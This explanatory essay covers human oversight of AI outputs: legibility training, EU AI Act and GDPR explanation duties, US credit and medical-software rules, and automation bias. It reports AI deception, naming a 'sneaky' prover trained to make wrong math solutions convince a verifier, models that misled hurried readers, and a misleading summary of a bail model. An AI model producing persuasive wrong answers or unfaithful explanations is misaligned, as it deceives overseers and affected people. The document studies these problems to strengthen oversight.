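Developers can also train a model to write answers that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school math problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

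Their alternative trains two models against each other. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger prover then plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The next verifier learns from solutions written in both roles, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness).

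Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. The final model was about as easy to check as the original and solved more problems, but it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". People also seemed to get worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

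Grade-school math is very different from the work that people will find hardest to supervise, and the method needs training problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on such problems will write checkable solutions to harder ones, but they did not test this with people.

### Can human judgment keep up?

Optimists expect better tools to extend what people can supervise. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that an agent should produce whatever makes its work easiest to check, given the task and the user. For instance, an agent that writes software to process data might add a short note on how it handled missing values. The argument relies on work being easier to judge than to do, as it was in the maze experiments. Some of the debate experiments also support the argument.

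Pessimists expect people to increasingly approve work they can't assess. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as the agents run, because neither testing beforehand nor reviewing the results will reliably catch their errors. It also argues that this supervision has become harder as the systems have become more capable. McAleese and colleagues are optimistic about critics but concede that models will keep improving while human intelligence will not. At some point, people may be unable to judge the critiques either. People also have less reason to check an agent's work as the agent becomes more accurate.

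The disagreement depends largely on whether serious errors can be reduced to something a person can confirm. A person could confirm the bug in the folder check because it came down to one line of code. A flawed research strategy may depend on dozens of judgments that only an expert could dispute, so a non-expert would have to accept or reject a critic's objection on trust. Experiments with small models that misled hurried readers, and with critics that caught bugs in short programs, can't establish how common errors like this will be.

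## What does the law require about explanations and automation bias?

In the European Union (EU), people can already demand an explanation when software alone makes an important decision about them. EU rules on interpretable AI outputs and automation bias (the tendency to favor an automated system's output over other evidence) will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and some medical software is exempt from regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. None of these rules specifies what share of AI errors people must catch.

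### The AI Act's duties

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or asylum decisions. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Software that labels moles would normally be in the second group, as a medical device. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

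Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover several topics, including accuracy and foreseeable risks. The article doesn't require an explanation of each output, so a provider could probably comply with good documentation, without offering heatmaps or similar explanations.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system.

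Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems, but only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whose dermatologist used mole-labelling software would normally have no such right.

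| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support staff's understanding of AI | Provider and deployer | February 2025 |
| 13 | Make output interpretable | Provider | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Enable oversight, including awareness of automation bias | Provider | Same as Article 13 |
| 26 | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Same as Article 13 |
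| 86 | Explain individual decisions | Deployer | August 2026, with uncertain effect |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, set the later dates. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also weakened Article 4, which now requires organizations only to support the development of AI literacy, not to ensure a sufficient level of it.

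Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists as unchanged. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear whether any system yet counts as high-risk under Article 86.

Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems sold or put into use before the postponed rules begin fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts almost every high-risk system now in use, even from Article 86, though a court could decide otherwise. A manufacturer that starts selling a diagnostic system before August 2028 could also keep selling it without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply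 by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Medical AI may get further relief, because the European Commission can limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

### Automated decisions and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Until the high-risk rules apply, the EU's main law on explanations is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

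A company can't necessarily avoid these rules by having an employee approve each result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Employees who rarely question a score are drawing strongly on it, so automation bias could help bring a decision under the GDPR.

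In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what meaningful information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested her credit was very good.

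An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The company must do this even if the calculation is complex. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible.

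The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. This leaves companies some room to choose a convenient explanation. Suppose an applicant would have qualified with either €200 more income a month or a different postcode. If the company mentions only income, its explanation is true, but the applicant won't learn that their postcode counted against them. The company must also make clear which data it used, which should prevent this omission if the duty is enforced.

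A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this. Inspection by an authority also offers some protection against false explanations. The law students who read Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading summary of a bail model could not have told from the summary alone that the model used race, but an investigator with access to the model could have.

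### Reviewable advice and credit refusals in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic programs as medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images, such as X-rays or photographs of moles, can't qualify.

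In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers describe their software's logic, data and validation in plain language. It also argued that automation bias is more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, or when a decision is urgent, and it excluded software from the exemption in either case.

The FDA relaxed the first of these limits in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The case for requiring lists was already uncertain, since radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when it came in a list of five. But the new policy also has a weakness, because software can be wrong about whether only one option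 is appropriate.

The condition about reviewing the basis requires only that professionals be able to do so. A developer does not have to show that professionals actually review the reasons, or that they catch more errors when they do.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or tell them that they can request the reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

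This rule requires explanations to be faithful, as does the European ruling's reference to principles "actually applied". Faithfulness is harder to achieve with a complex model than with a simple scorecard, because methods such as LIME and SHAP can score the same factors differently. The choice of method could affect which reasons a lender reports as the principal ones.

### Contesting decisions, assigning responsibility and catching errors

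The experiments on reliance mostly tested whether explanations help a decision-maker catch an AI system's errors. But the Court of Justice said the main purpose of the GDPR's right to information is to let the affected person contest a decision. Evidence that explanations fail to help decision-makers catch errors doesn't show that they fail to help affected people contest decisions.

Unlike a study participant judging 50 reviews for a few cents each, someone who contests a decision has only one case to examine and a strong reason to examine it. They may also know facts that the decision-maker doesn't. If a lender says it refused a loan because of a missed payment, the applicant can easily check that and may be able to prove that they paid on time, even if nobody can verify the prediction that they would default.

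Explanations may still not work well for this purpose. A plausible explanation could persuade people to accept an unjust refusal, just as rationales persuade users to accept wrong answers. A proper test would give refused applicants different explanations and count how many wrong refusals they challenged successfully and how many correct refusals they challenged unsuccessfully.

An explanation can also help to hold someone responsible for a decision, even if the explanation is false. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Austrian court had grounds to question the company's explanation because it did not fit the result. For this purpose, an explanation has to be on record, and people have to be able to compare it with what the system did, but it need not have changed anyone's mind when the decision was made.

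An explanation's faithfulness to the real reason for a decision matters more in law than it does to someone checking a single answer. If a lender refuses someone because of their postcode and then gives a respectable reason it found afterwards, it misleads both the applicant who wants to contest the refusal and the regulator who investigates it.

Article 14 is meant to catch errors, since its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The findings on overreliance are directly relevant to it.

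### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias has technical, psychological and social causes, and that a provider controls only some of them. The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where time pressure or a manager's expectations may matter more than anything on the screen. They also note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, although overseers are subject to others, including algorithm aversion.

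Experiments give some support to this criticism. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI's confidence scores were biased, most recognized the bias, but their final decisions were no better.

Awareness of automation bias could also make people warier of all advice without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and its overseers accept 80 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. If a warning lowers those rates to 66 and 33 percent, d', which measures how well the overseers tell right answers from wrong ones, stays about the same. They catch 34 more errors but reject 112 more right answers, so their correct judgments fall from 740 to 662. The warning would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of some decisions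 about asylum or cancer, but Article 14 leaves it to others to judge which ones.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires more than awareness. Deployers must choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and Article 14 requires that those people can override the system. These duties address causes of automation bias that a warning can't, such as an employee's fear of contradicting the software. The Act also includes a check that doesn't depend on awareness of bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

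The reply is right about the text of the law, but authority helps only people who can tell which outputs to reject. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study had full authority to refuse a dangerous command, but most approved it. Competence seems more promising, although experienced radiologists were still much less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions. The duty to give overseers the necessary support may be both the least noticed and the most likely to make a difference. If that support includes enough time to check answers, overseers are under less pressure to accept them unread.

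### How could anyone test compliance?

Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority has to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. They propose that technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

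These standards matter because the Act presumes that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the relevant harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially published. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready.

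DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, on testing for it, and on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. According to the contents list, both clauses on automation bias fit on one page with the start of the next topic, so the testing clause is unlikely to describe an experiment in much detail.

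*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the instructions mention automation bias and that the override button works, but needs an experiment to find out whether overseers press the button in the right cases.

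Research on reliance suggests that such an experiment would need planted errors with known answers, because real cases contain too few errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If a system errs in 2 percent of cases, an overseer who reviews 500 real cases will see about ten errors. A catch rate of 70 percent measured on ten errors is uncertain by nearly 30 percentage points either way. Planting 100 errors would reduce the uncertainty to about nine points.

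They would also have to count how many correct outputs overseers rejected, because a provider could otherwise pass by making people suspicious of everything. The planted errors would have to be rare and spread over a long session. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a short test would make oversight look more effective than it is.
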